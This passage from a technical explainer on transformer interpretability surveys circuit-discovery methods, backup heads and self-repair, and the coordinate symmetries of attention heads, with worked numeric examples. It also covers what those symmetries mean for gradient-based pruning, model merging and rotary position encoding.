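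Next, Wang and colleagues used the queries of the name movers as the receiver and found four heads that influence those queries, which is an example of query composition. These heads attend from the final token to the second "John", and their output steers the name movers away from "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The four heads depend on other heads through their values. Some of these attend from the second "John" to the first, while others are induction heads that attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". The induction heads depend on previous-token heads through their keys, so all three kinds of composition occur in this task. The information the heads pass along is mostly about the position of the first "John" and less about the name itself.

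The finished circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over corrupted prompts, the logit difference was still 3.10, or 87 percent of the original. That figure depends on the MLP blocks, which they left intact. The model could not do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer were removed.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that make the model fail. If the model picks out "John" because "John" occurs twice, a second "Mary" should interfere. They put a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge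 that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Cheaper methods

Path patching took a lot of manual work because researchers had to choose each receiver and interpret each result. Later methods automate the search. Most treat heads and MLP blocks as the nodes of a graph, and link two nodes if the later one can read the earlier one's output. Papers call these links "edges", but "connections" is clearer because they join components rather than tokens. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections.

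ACDC, a method Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, patches each connection and removes those whose effect on the output is below a threshold. It still requires running the model a great many times. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that searching connection by connection takes too much computation as models grow, and searches for important nodes instead.

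Attribution patching estimates the results of these experiments instead of running them. The gradient of the metric at a receiver's input measures how strongly the metric responds to a tiny change there. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the sender's outputs on the two prompts approximates the effect of patching the connection between them. Scoring every connection takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

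The estimate can be badly wrong when attention is nearly all on one token. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 8 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.9997, and patching its score down to 0 would reduce the weight to 0.5. But the gradient of softmax at a score of 8 is only 0.0003, so the estimated fall is 0.003, while the real fall is 0.4997. Elhage and colleagues warned that gradients could miss the previous-token head for this reason, because softmax is nearly flat when an induction head puts almost all its attention on one token.

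A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the original and the corrupted prompt. In the example, five evenly spaced scores between 8 and 0 (7.2, 5.6, 4, 2.4 and 0.8) give an estimate of 0.4996. EAP-IG needs one backward pass per point, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds connections without interventions, and calculates that whether this takes less compute than EAP-IG depends on how many locations in the model are compared.

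Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, gave up the corrupted prompt as well. They take the vectors that are added together to make a token's residual stream and ask how close each one is to the sum. If y is the sum and z is one of the vectors, its closeness is

max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total over all the vectors gives each one's importance. For example, (3, 2), (1, 1) and (0, −1) add up to (4, 2). Their closeness values are 5, 2 and 0, so their importances are 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The method starts at the final token's last residual stream vector, keeps the edges above a threshold, and repeats the procedure at the tokens and layers they come from.

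This method needs only a single forward pass. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds on the name task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC on 50 prompts, a figure they took from the ACDC paper. Most of the heads in their routes are ones that Wang and colleagues had found, but the routes also include several heads that are active on practically every prompt. Those extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside path patching, also reports that it tends to find larger circuits and more generic components.

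Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, object that these importances have no sign and follow only the values. A head that suppresses a name can look the same as one that promotes it, and the heads that steered a name mover towards "Mary" get no credit for doing so. Their method, UNPACK, also uses one forward pass and no interventions. It starts with the amount each head and MLP block adds to the predicted token's logit, and divides each head's amount among the source tokens. It then finds which earlier components produced the head's queries, keys and values, passes the credit back to them, and repeats this until it reaches the vectors the model first looked up. The result is a list of routes, each with a positive or negative amount and with every step labelled as a query, key or value step.

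They tested six versions of UNPACK on 100 name prompts in GPT-2 small. The best version gave "Mary" the most credit of any token in 97 percent of prompts, while the best version that followed only the keys did so in 21 percent. UNPACK also recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had described. Tracing back from the relevant heads turned up the expected earlier heads in at least 95 percent of cases, usually among the top three attention heads for that kind of composition. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, "Mary" received the most credit on every prompt.

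These results are weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown connections, because Chen, van Stein and Plaat looked for each connection in the kind of composition where Wang and colleagues had already found it. When they rank all components together, MLP blocks and early heads get a lot of credit simply because many routes pass through them, and they have no general solution to this yet. They have also tested the method only on the name task.

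| Method | What it measures | Computation | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Change in the output when one path carries another prompt's activations | One patched run per path and prompt | 87% of the logit difference on the name task |
| Attribution patching | Linear estimate of that change | Two forward passes and one backward pass; more backward passes for EAP-IG | EAP-IG has the best average on MIB |
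| Information flow routes | Closeness of each vector to the sum it joins | One forward pass | Finds most known heads on the name task, plus generic ones |
| UNPACK | Signed credit for a logit, traced through queries, keys and values | One forward pass, then scoring that grows with the square of the number of layers | Known connections in at least 95% of traces |

Only patching involves changing the model's computation and observing the effect. The other methods find candidate flows faster, but researchers still need to test a flow before claiming that it caused an output.

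### Heads that take over

Interventions can also mislead. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because eight other heads took over. Before the removal, these backup heads had mostly not moved the correct name to the output. Ablation alone would therefore have suggested that the name movers hardly mattered.

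Similarly, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when a model recalls facts, removing one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced two causes of the recovery in the name task. First, backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed. Second, some heads normally lower the logit of a copied name, and they stop doing so when the name hasn't been copied.

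Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Across a million tokens, they replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, and they ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

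Layer normalisation produces some of the repair without a backup head. It divides the final residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream is scaled up. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by about 2 percent. The rest of the stream supplied 9.5, which becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30 percent of self-repair.

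Researchers can allow for backups by measuring the direct effect as well as the total effect, and by removing heads in groups. Wang and colleagues used group removal to test whether their circuit included everything the model uses. If it did, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar performance. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the entire original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something, and the sets didn't make it obvious what.

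Methods that only observe an ordinary run avoid the problem because they never trigger the backup heads. They will also miss heads that are inactive on that prompt. Omitting them is correct for explaining that output, but not for predicting what would happen if someone disabled part of the model.

### Compared with what?

A patching result depends on the corrupted prompt. In the name task, a name should come next in both prompts, so patching can't find the heads that make the model predict a name at all. The extra heads in Ferrando and Voita's routes are probably general heads like these. They mattered as much to predictions in sentences with three different names as to the prediction of "Mary".

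Ferrando and Voita give another example from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Earlier researchers had compared such prompts with ones where the first year ended in 01. But a model that has read "1701" still needs to choose a larger number, since "00" would be wrong. Ferrando and Voita's importance scores for the relevant heads stayed about the same when the first year ended in 01, but fell when it ended in 00. They conclude that patching is fragile, though they showed the difference with their own scores and did not repeat the patching.

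The choice of metric can also hide a head's effect. If a head adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", both names become about 7.4 times as probable relative to every other word, but the difference between their logits stays the same. A researcher who uses that difference as the metric will score the head zero.

This doesn't make the results wrong. Patching helps explain why a model gives one output rather than another on one prompt rather than another, and the explanation is useful as long as the researcher states both comparisons. Repeating the experiment with different corrupted prompts and metrics shows which parts of the explanation depend on those choices.

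Researchers also score finished circuits in different ways, and Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two of them. The stricter method keeps only the connections that the search selected. The more common one keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. This second method made circuits appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate, because it restores many connections that the search had removed.

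### Small flows and missing heads

Every method needs a cutoff, which can exclude many small contributions that add up to a large one. In their tests on GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita used an importance threshold of 0.03. If 50 vectors each had an importance of 0.02, the method would discard all of them, even though they made up the whole sum. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice in circuit discovery as adding the top-ranked connections until the circuit reproduces at least about 80 percent of the model's performance. This criterion allows up to about a fifth of the performance to go unexplained.

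Removing everything below the cutoff at once, as Wang and colleagues did when they measured the 87 percent, reveals small flows that add up, but not omissions that cancel each other out. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that write against the correct name. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their larger circuit. Yet the smaller circuit was easier to prove incomplete, because removing random sets of heads was enough to expose a gap. A good score for the whole circuit is therefore weak evidence that it contains the right parts.

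### One task, many circuits

A circuit may also describe only the prompts used to find it. For example, Wang and colleagues found that in the sentences with a second "Mary", heads that normally attend to the repeated "John" also attended to the repeated "Mary". They had not analysed how the circuit works in that case. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite later work in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless variations of the task, and other work in which circuits traced separately for each prompt could be grouped into families.

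Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different inputs lead to different mechanisms in a controlled experiment. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the correct answer after "A B C D … A B C" was D. The researchers used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. This looks like evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

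But the differences had little to do with frequency. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band also improved performance on the others, and repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests did find separate mechanisms in those models. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences between the features inside a component.

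They advise running the search several times, keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing each circuit on every kind of input before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms. This is sensible and takes little effort compared with interpreting a circuit that another run would not have found.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that tasks generally have many valid circuits. Unlike backup heads, these circuits would all support the task without an ablation to activate them. The researchers searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that do the name task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already selected. They found two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of these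 sizes would share about 46. They also found a subnetwork with just three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, the search still found another good subnetwork.

The experiments show that finding a circuit that works does not prove it is the only one. They are weaker evidence that the intact model runs many independent mechanisms side by side. A search that can choose among 32,500 connections, with everything else set to zero, may assemble a solution that the model never uses. One result supports this possibility. Removing the first subnetwork while keeping all the other connections reduced accuracy to 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 connections remained. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second subnetwork works only when the rest of the model is set to zero. In either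 case, the second subnetwork was not an independent copy that could replace the first.

### Larger models and longer texts

Most of this evidence comes from small models and sentences of about 15 tokens. Ferrando and Voita applied their method to Llama 2 7B and found that heads that attend to the previous token or join the pieces of a split word were important on text in general. Other heads were active mainly on code or on text in several languages. Preparing the 6.9-billion-parameter model for UNPACK took much longer than preparing GPT-2 small, and Chen, van Stein and Plaat expect to need further shortcuts for models above 10 billion parameters.

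*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is software that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It builds a graph whose nodes are features instead of heads. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate the MLP blocks. The software holds the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream fixed at their values for one prompt. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features, so the software can compute the direct effect of one feature on another exactly, without a corrupted prompt.

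Long texts remain difficult. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the table of effects between pairs of features grows with the square of the length. Hanna and colleagues let users limit how many features they trace, but this brings back the problem of small flows below a cutoff.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out query and key composition. On the name task, such a graph could show that information about "Mary" reached the final token, but not that the second "John" had caused the name movers to attend to "Mary". Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their circuits often miss features relevant to attention. Explaining why a head attended to a particular token also requires tracing the contributions to the head's queries and keys.

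## Why can the coordinates of keys, queries and values not be read one at a time?

Individual coordinates of queries, keys and values are much harder to interpret than the neurons of MLP blocks, because a head that behaves identically can have different numbers in every one of these coordinates. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a head attended to a particular token, and finds that coordinate 17 of the query and key contributes most of the score. They could collect other tokens whose keys are large in coordinate 17 and look for what they have in common. Researchers study MLP neurons in this way, sometimes with success, but the method is much harder to justify for coordinates that can change without affecting the head's behavior.

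### What makes an axis special

A basis is a set of directions that we can combine to build every vector in a space in exactly one way. A vector's coordinates are the amounts of each direction needed to build it. In the usual basis of (1, 0) and (0, 1), one vector has the coordinates (3, 1). In the basis of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same vector has the coordinates (2, 1), because 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1). Both descriptions are correct, and there is nothing about the vector itself that makes one basis a better choice than the other.

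*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its directions. Word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for words, are its example of vectors without such a basis. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and adjust the next weights to undo the change, the model behaves identically, but the embeddings have completely different coordinates. We can still find meaningful directions among them, such as the gender direction given by the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", but there is no reason to expect that direction to lie along a coordinate axis.

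The neurons of an MLP block do have a privileged basis, because the block applies its nonlinear function to each number separately. Suppose that function sets negative numbers to zero, so that (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.83, 1.41). The function leaves these positive numbers unchanged, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The rotation changes what the block computes, and no adjustment of the next matrix can correct this for all inputs.

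Reordering the neurons doesn't change the block's output. We can swap the two numbers, apply the function, and swap them back, and the result is still (3, 0). Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, explain that this is why researchers looking for equivalent versions of an MLP block consider reorderings and not rotations. With this function, we can also multiply a neuron's value by a positive number and divide by the same number in the next matrix. A neuron's position in the list and its scale are therefore arbitrary, but its axis is not.

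Plain attention has no step that treats the coordinates of a query, key or value separately. Softmax is nonlinear, but it acts on the scores, after the dot product has summed over the coordinates. The head only averages the values and multiplies the result by W_O. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the only vectors in a transformer with privileged bases are tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations, and they consider it meaningless to look for "neurons" in queries, keys, values or the residual stream. Each coordinate of a token vector stands for one vocabulary entry, and each coordinate of an attention pattern stands for one source token.

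### One score from many pairs of vectors

Let q be the query of a destination token and k the key of a source token. Choose any invertible matrix M, which means that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. Now replace W_K with M W_K, and W_Q with M⁻ᵀ W_Q, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M with its rows and columns exchanged. Every key k becomes Mk and every query q becomes M⁻ᵀq. The new score is

(M⁻ᵀ q)ᵀ (M k) = qᵀ M⁻¹ M k = qᵀ k,

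which is the old score. This holds for every pair of tokens in every text, so the attention pattern and the model's output also stay the same. (Some heads add a constant vector, called a bias, to their queries and keys. The biases then have to change along with the weights, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) spells out.)

The table shows one query and one key in three coordinate systems. The first row uses the original coordinates. The second uses the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the third uses M with rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, −0.2).

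| Coordinates | Query | Key | First product | Second product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second system | (2, −1) | (4, 3) | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Third system | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Someone who reads the coordinates one at a time would conclude from the first row that the second coordinate supplies most of the score, from the second row that it lowers the score, and from the third that it plays no part. The three heads behave identically, so at most one of these conclusions could be about what the head does, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

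Even the zero point of the keys can be arbitrary. If a head adds the same vector b to all its keys, every score for a given destination rises by the same amount, q·b. With q = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0), scores of 5 and 3 become 7 and 5. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights don't change. (Rotary position encoding breaks this equivalence, because it rotates b by a different angle at each position.)

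The values have the same freedom. For any invertible matrix N, replace W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹. The head's output at token i is then

W_O N⁻¹ Σ_j A_ij N W_V x_j = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j,

because multiplying every value by N and then averaging is the same as averaging first and then multiplying by N.

In the toy head from the first section, the values of "Anna", "lost" and "her" were (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their weighted average was (0.90, 1.80). If N has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the values become (3, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the average becomes (2.70, 1.80). The rows of W_O change from (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1). The output is therefore (1.80, 0, 2.70 − 1.80), or (1.80, 0, 0.90), the same as before. In the original coordinates, only "lost" had a value with a zero in the first coordinate. That zero depended on the choice of coordinates,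 since in the new ones the number is 1, the same as for "her".

Some papers describe a smaller freedom for queries and keys. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) multiply both by the same matrix, which preserves the scores only if the matrix is a rotation or a reflection. If queries and keys can be multiplied by different matrices, M can be any invertible matrix. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes this larger freedom as keys and queries transforming in opposite ways.

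### How much of a head is arbitrary

A d × d matrix has d² entries, and nearly every choice of entries makes it invertible. A head therefore has d² free numbers for its queries and keys and another d² for its values and outputs. With 64 dimensions, each head has 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 free numbers.

We can check half of this figure by counting the numbers needed to specify the QK matrix. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, this is a 512 × 512 matrix of rank 64, which takes 64 × (2 × 512 − 64) = 61,440 numbers. W_Q and W_K together hold 65,536, which is 4,096 more, and 4,096 is the number of entries in M. The head's four matrices hold 131,072 numbers, so only about 6 percent of this total is arbitrary. But the arbitrary part affects every coordinate of every query, key and value, so we can't remove it by setting aside a few weights.

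The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists one such choice of matrix per head for queries and keys, another for values and outputs, and the freedom to reorder the heads. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) consider an attention layer without position encoding, in which every weight matrix has full rank and no two heads have the same QK matrix. They prove that any slightly different weights that compute the same function must come from the original ones through matrices like M and N, which leave each head's QK and OV matrices unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover reordering the heads, because that is a large change to the weights. The QK and OV matrices therefore contain everything the function determines about a head, and the remaining numbers only record a choice of coordinates.

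Many recent models allow fewer choices of coordinates because several query heads share one set of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Suppose two heads share the key (1, 3) and have the queries (2, 1) and (1, 0), so their scores are 5 and 1. If we change the key to (4, 3) and adjust only the first head's query to keep its score at 5, the second head's score becomes 4. To keep the second score at 1, we also have to change that head's query to (1, −1). All the query heads in a group therefore use the same M. They also share values, so they use the same N, which each head's W_O has to undo.

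Nguyen and Montúfar's theorem also covers query heads that share keys and values in groups, and gives one pair of matrices per group. A layer with 32 query heads of 64 dimensions in 8 groups then has 8 × 2 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 numbers that can be chosen freely, compared with 262,144 if each head had its own keys and values. Sharing doesn't give any coordinate a meaning, but it makes the query heads in a group comparable. If two of them produce the same query for a token, their queries are equal in every coordinate system. Queries from heads in different groups can be equal in one system and different in another.

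### When a measurement depends on the units

Arbitrary coordinates can distort results even if nobody looks at individual coordinates. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examined ranking heads by their gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction error responds to small changes in the weights. Engineers use such rankings to prune a model by removing the heads that seem to matter least.

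If we divide a head's query weights by 10 and multiply its key weights by 10, every score stays the same. But a small change to a query weight now has ten times its former effect, so the query gradient becomes ten times as long, while the key gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length. If the two gradients had lengths 3 and 4, their combined length was 5. After the rescaling, their lengths are 30 and 0.4, for a combined length of about 30. Judged by gradient length, the head now looks six times as important, although its behavior hasn't changed. Kim proves that, as long as no gradient is zero, choosing a suitable factor for each head can produce any ranking of the heads.

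Kim then rescaled heads in trained models and checked each time that the predictions had stayed the same. In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling had a median of one head in common. Pruning was affected most in ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, on the task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The rankings before and after rescaling each selected 22 heads for removal and differed on four of them. The model pruned using the rescaled coordinates was right 94.84 percent of the time, while the one pruned using the original coordinates, which training happened to produce, was right 50.92 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

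Kim chose the factors, however, and they created more imbalance than Kim found in eight public models, where factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. The mildest rescalings in the tests also did less damage. In 324 tests on one small model, the average overlap between the top three heads was 79 percent with mild rescaling and 51 percent with aggressive rescaling. Even so, a mild rescaling of values and outputs led to pruned models whose accuracies differed by 18 percentage points on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The results show that the ranking is unreliable in principle, but not how often it has misled anyone in practice.

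Measuring what a head does avoids the problem. When Kim ranked heads by removing each one and observing the output, the top three were the same in all 66 tests. Multiplying the length of each gradient by the length of its weights also gave stable rankings, because the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel. Kim points out that a stable ranking can still be a bad one, so pruning by it may remove important heads.

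The patching methods from the previous section mostly pass this test as well. Path patching works on what a head writes to the residual stream, which doesn't depend on M or N. If we apply attribution patching to a query, M⁻ᵀ multiplies the change in activations and M multiplies the gradient, so the estimate stays the same, although the contributions of single coordinates change. Ferrando and Voita's closeness measure is an exception, because it adds the absolute values of residual stream coordinates, which are arbitrary too. In the earlier example with the vectors (3, 2), (1, 1) and (0, −1), rotating everything by 45 degrees changes the importances slightly, from 0.71, 0.29 and 0 to 0.75, 0.25 and 0, even though the flow of information is the same.

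### What keeps its meaning

A key has meaning only together with the queries that the head compares it with. Its length, for example, depends on the choice of coordinates. In the table above, the key has a length of 3.16 in the original coordinates and 5 in the second system, while the query's length is 2.24 in both. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, falls from 0.71 to 0.45. But the product of the two lengths and the cosine is 5 in both systems. Angles between keys also depend on the coordinates. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but the same M turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. Grouping tokens by how similar their keys look therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

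This also affects Gu and colleagues' explanation of the attention sink in Llama 3 8B, which relied on the direction of the first token's keys. The high scores are a fact about the model, but dividing them into a contribution from length and another from direction depends partly on the coordinates. (Llama 3 uses rotary position encoding, which leaves less room for such changes.)

Other relations stay the same under every change of coordinates. If one key is the sum of two others, it remains their sum, because M(a + b) = Ma + Mb. If every plural noun's key differs from its singular's key by the same vector, the difference is still the same for every noun after the change, although that vector has new coordinates. If a set of keys lies in a three-dimensional subspace, it still does. A direction or a subspace can therefore have meaning, even though a coordinate axis is no more likely to have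 meaning than any other direction. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, report interpretable low-dimensional query-key subspaces in large language models, including some for semantic categories.

The QK and OV matrices don't change. Suppose u is the direction of a feature in the destination token's residual stream and w is the direction of a feature in the source token's. The number uᵀ W_QK w measures how much the two features together add to the score before scaling, and it is the same for every M. The vector W_OV w, which the head writes when it attends to w, is the same for every N. Using either quantity still requires finding the right directions in the residual stream, which is a separate problem.

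The symmetry also doesn't prove that a trained model's coordinates are meaningless. The model would behave identically in other coordinates, but training produces one particular set of weights and might favour some coordinates over others. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimizer treats all the equivalent versions of a transformer alike. So a researcher who finds that coordinate 17 of some key is large for plural nouns may have found a real regularity in those weights. But plain attention gives no reason to expect that regularity, or to expect it again in another model trained from a different random start.

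*Toy Models of Superposition* emphasises that features often don't line up with a privileged basis even where one exists. So even when the architecture gives an axis a special role, the coordinate along it may not have a single recognisable meaning either.

### Merging models by rotation

Arbitrary coordinates cause trouble when engineers merge two models by averaging their weights. Suppose a head has one dimension and reads one number from the residual stream. In the first model its query and key weights are both 1, and in the second they are both −1. The product is 1 in each case, so the heads are equivalent. But both weights average to 0, so the merged head gives every token the same score. If we first flip both signs in the second model, which doesn't change its behaviour, both weights average to 1 and the merged head gives the same scores as the originals.

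Zhang and colleagues do this with rotations and reflections in 64 or so dimensions. For each head, they look for the matrix R that brings the queries and keys of one model as close as possible to those of the other, measured by the sum of squared differences between the weights. There is an exact solution. With biases left out, they compute

W_Q1 W_Q2ᵀ + W_K1 W_K2ᵀ,

where 1 and 2 denote the models, and factor the result into a rotation or reflection U, a diagonal matrix, and another rotation or reflection Vᵀ. The best R is UVᵀ. They find a second matrix for the values and outputs in the same way, and then average the weights as usual. MLP neurons have to keep their axes, so for those the method can only look for the best reordering.

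They tested this on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, after training copies of each on different datasets. They aligned only the attention layers. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for models merged by simple averaging. The tasks were recognising emotions in text and finding names of people, places and the like. The last row gives the merged models' scores on CoNLL, a collection of texts that wasn't in their training data.

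| Task | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, aligned | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 35.87 | 35.87 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Names | 60.88 | 60.88 | 27.54 | 31.31 |
| Names, new texts | 26.86 | 26.87 | 10.80 | 23.30 |

Alignment more than doubled DeBERTa's score on the new texts but made almost no difference to RoBERTa's. With two more elaborate averaging methods, the gains ranged from nothing to about 6 points, and one score fell by 0.01. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which overstates these results. They suggest that larger models benefit more because they have more parameters to align, but two models are too few to show this. The copies of each model also started from the same pretrained weights, so their coordinates may have had little time to diverge.

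Aligning two image classifiers before merging them by simple averaging raised the merged model's accuracy from 7.60 to 10.22 percent, which is still no better than guessing among the task's ten classes. With the best merging method tested, alignment raised accuracy from 32.08 to 32.50 percent. But aligning a pair of DeBERTa models took under 2 seconds, while training one copy took about three and a half hours.

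The symmetry follows from algebra, so these results are little evidence against it. They suggest that mismatched coordinates are only one reason averaged models fail. Two models may also have learned different QK and OV matrices, and no rotation inside a head can remove that difference. For interpretability, comparing coordinate 17 of a head in one model with coordinate 17 of the corresponding head in another is pointless unless someone has aligned the two heads first.

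This freedom is also useful for compressing models. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the values of each head to suppress unusually large numbers, which make a model harder to store at low precision. After such a step, a model's coordinates suit its storage format and may differ from those it had at the end of training.

### Attention without queries and keys

François and Ravera propose another way to deal with arbitrary coordinates, which is to describe each head by its QK and OV matrices and treat these products as the quantities that a model learns. Their argument is mainly about training. When an optimizer adjusts W_Q and W_K separately, part of each step can go into changing only the head's coordinate system, which could not happen if the optimizer adjusted the products directly.

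Training an OV matrix directly is difficult because an ordinary step on all its entries would generally raise its rank above the head dimension, and no head of that size could then implement it. François and Ravera suggest two remedies. The optimizer can replace the matrix after each step with the closest one of a permitted rank, or it can store the matrix as a product of two thin ones, A and B, which keeps the rank low automatically. But for any invertible S, the pair AS and S⁻¹B has the same product as A and B, so the second remedy brings back the arbitrary choice of coordinates that the proposal was meant to remove.

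They also acknowledge that normalisation and rotary encoding reduce the symmetry in real transformers. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether training on the products would be faster or more stable. None of this is an obstacle to reading a trained model. A researcher can multiply the matrices together once, after training, so it hardly matters that the products are impractical for running the model.

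## Do trained models line up with the coordinate axes anyway?

Most current language models modify plain attention in ways that leave much less freedom to choose coordinates for queries and keys. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) ties these coordinates together in fixed pairs, and some models also scale each coordinate separately. Neither change affects the values. Training can also favour particular axes for reasons unrelated to the architecture, but almost all the evidence for this comes from the residual stream.

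### Rotating one pair

RoPE splits a query or key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by 90 degrees per token, a query at position 10 turns by 900 degrees and a key at position 9 by 810. Turning both arrows by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so only the difference of 90 degrees matters. Position therefore affects the score only through how far apart the tokens are.

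Suppose the query's coordinates in this pair are (2, 1) and the key's are (3, 1). We can leave the key fixed and rotate only the query by the difference.

| Distance in tokens | Query after turning | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 7 |
| 1 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| 2 | (−2, −1) | −7 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 7 |

Real pairs turn more slowly, each at its own speed, and the head adds up their contributions. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues point out in *Round and Round We Go!* (2024) that the fastest pairs carry content poorly, because moving a token by one place changes their contribution greatly. The slowest pairs hardly change over hundreds of tokens.

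### What the rotation leaves free

In plain attention, we can multiply all keys by any invertible matrix M and all queries by M⁻ᵀ without changing a score. With RoPE, a rotation R stands between the query and the key, and the new score is

qᵀ M⁻¹ R M k.

This equals the old score, qᵀ R k, for all queries and keys only if RM = MR at every distance. Most matrices M don't satisfy this condition.

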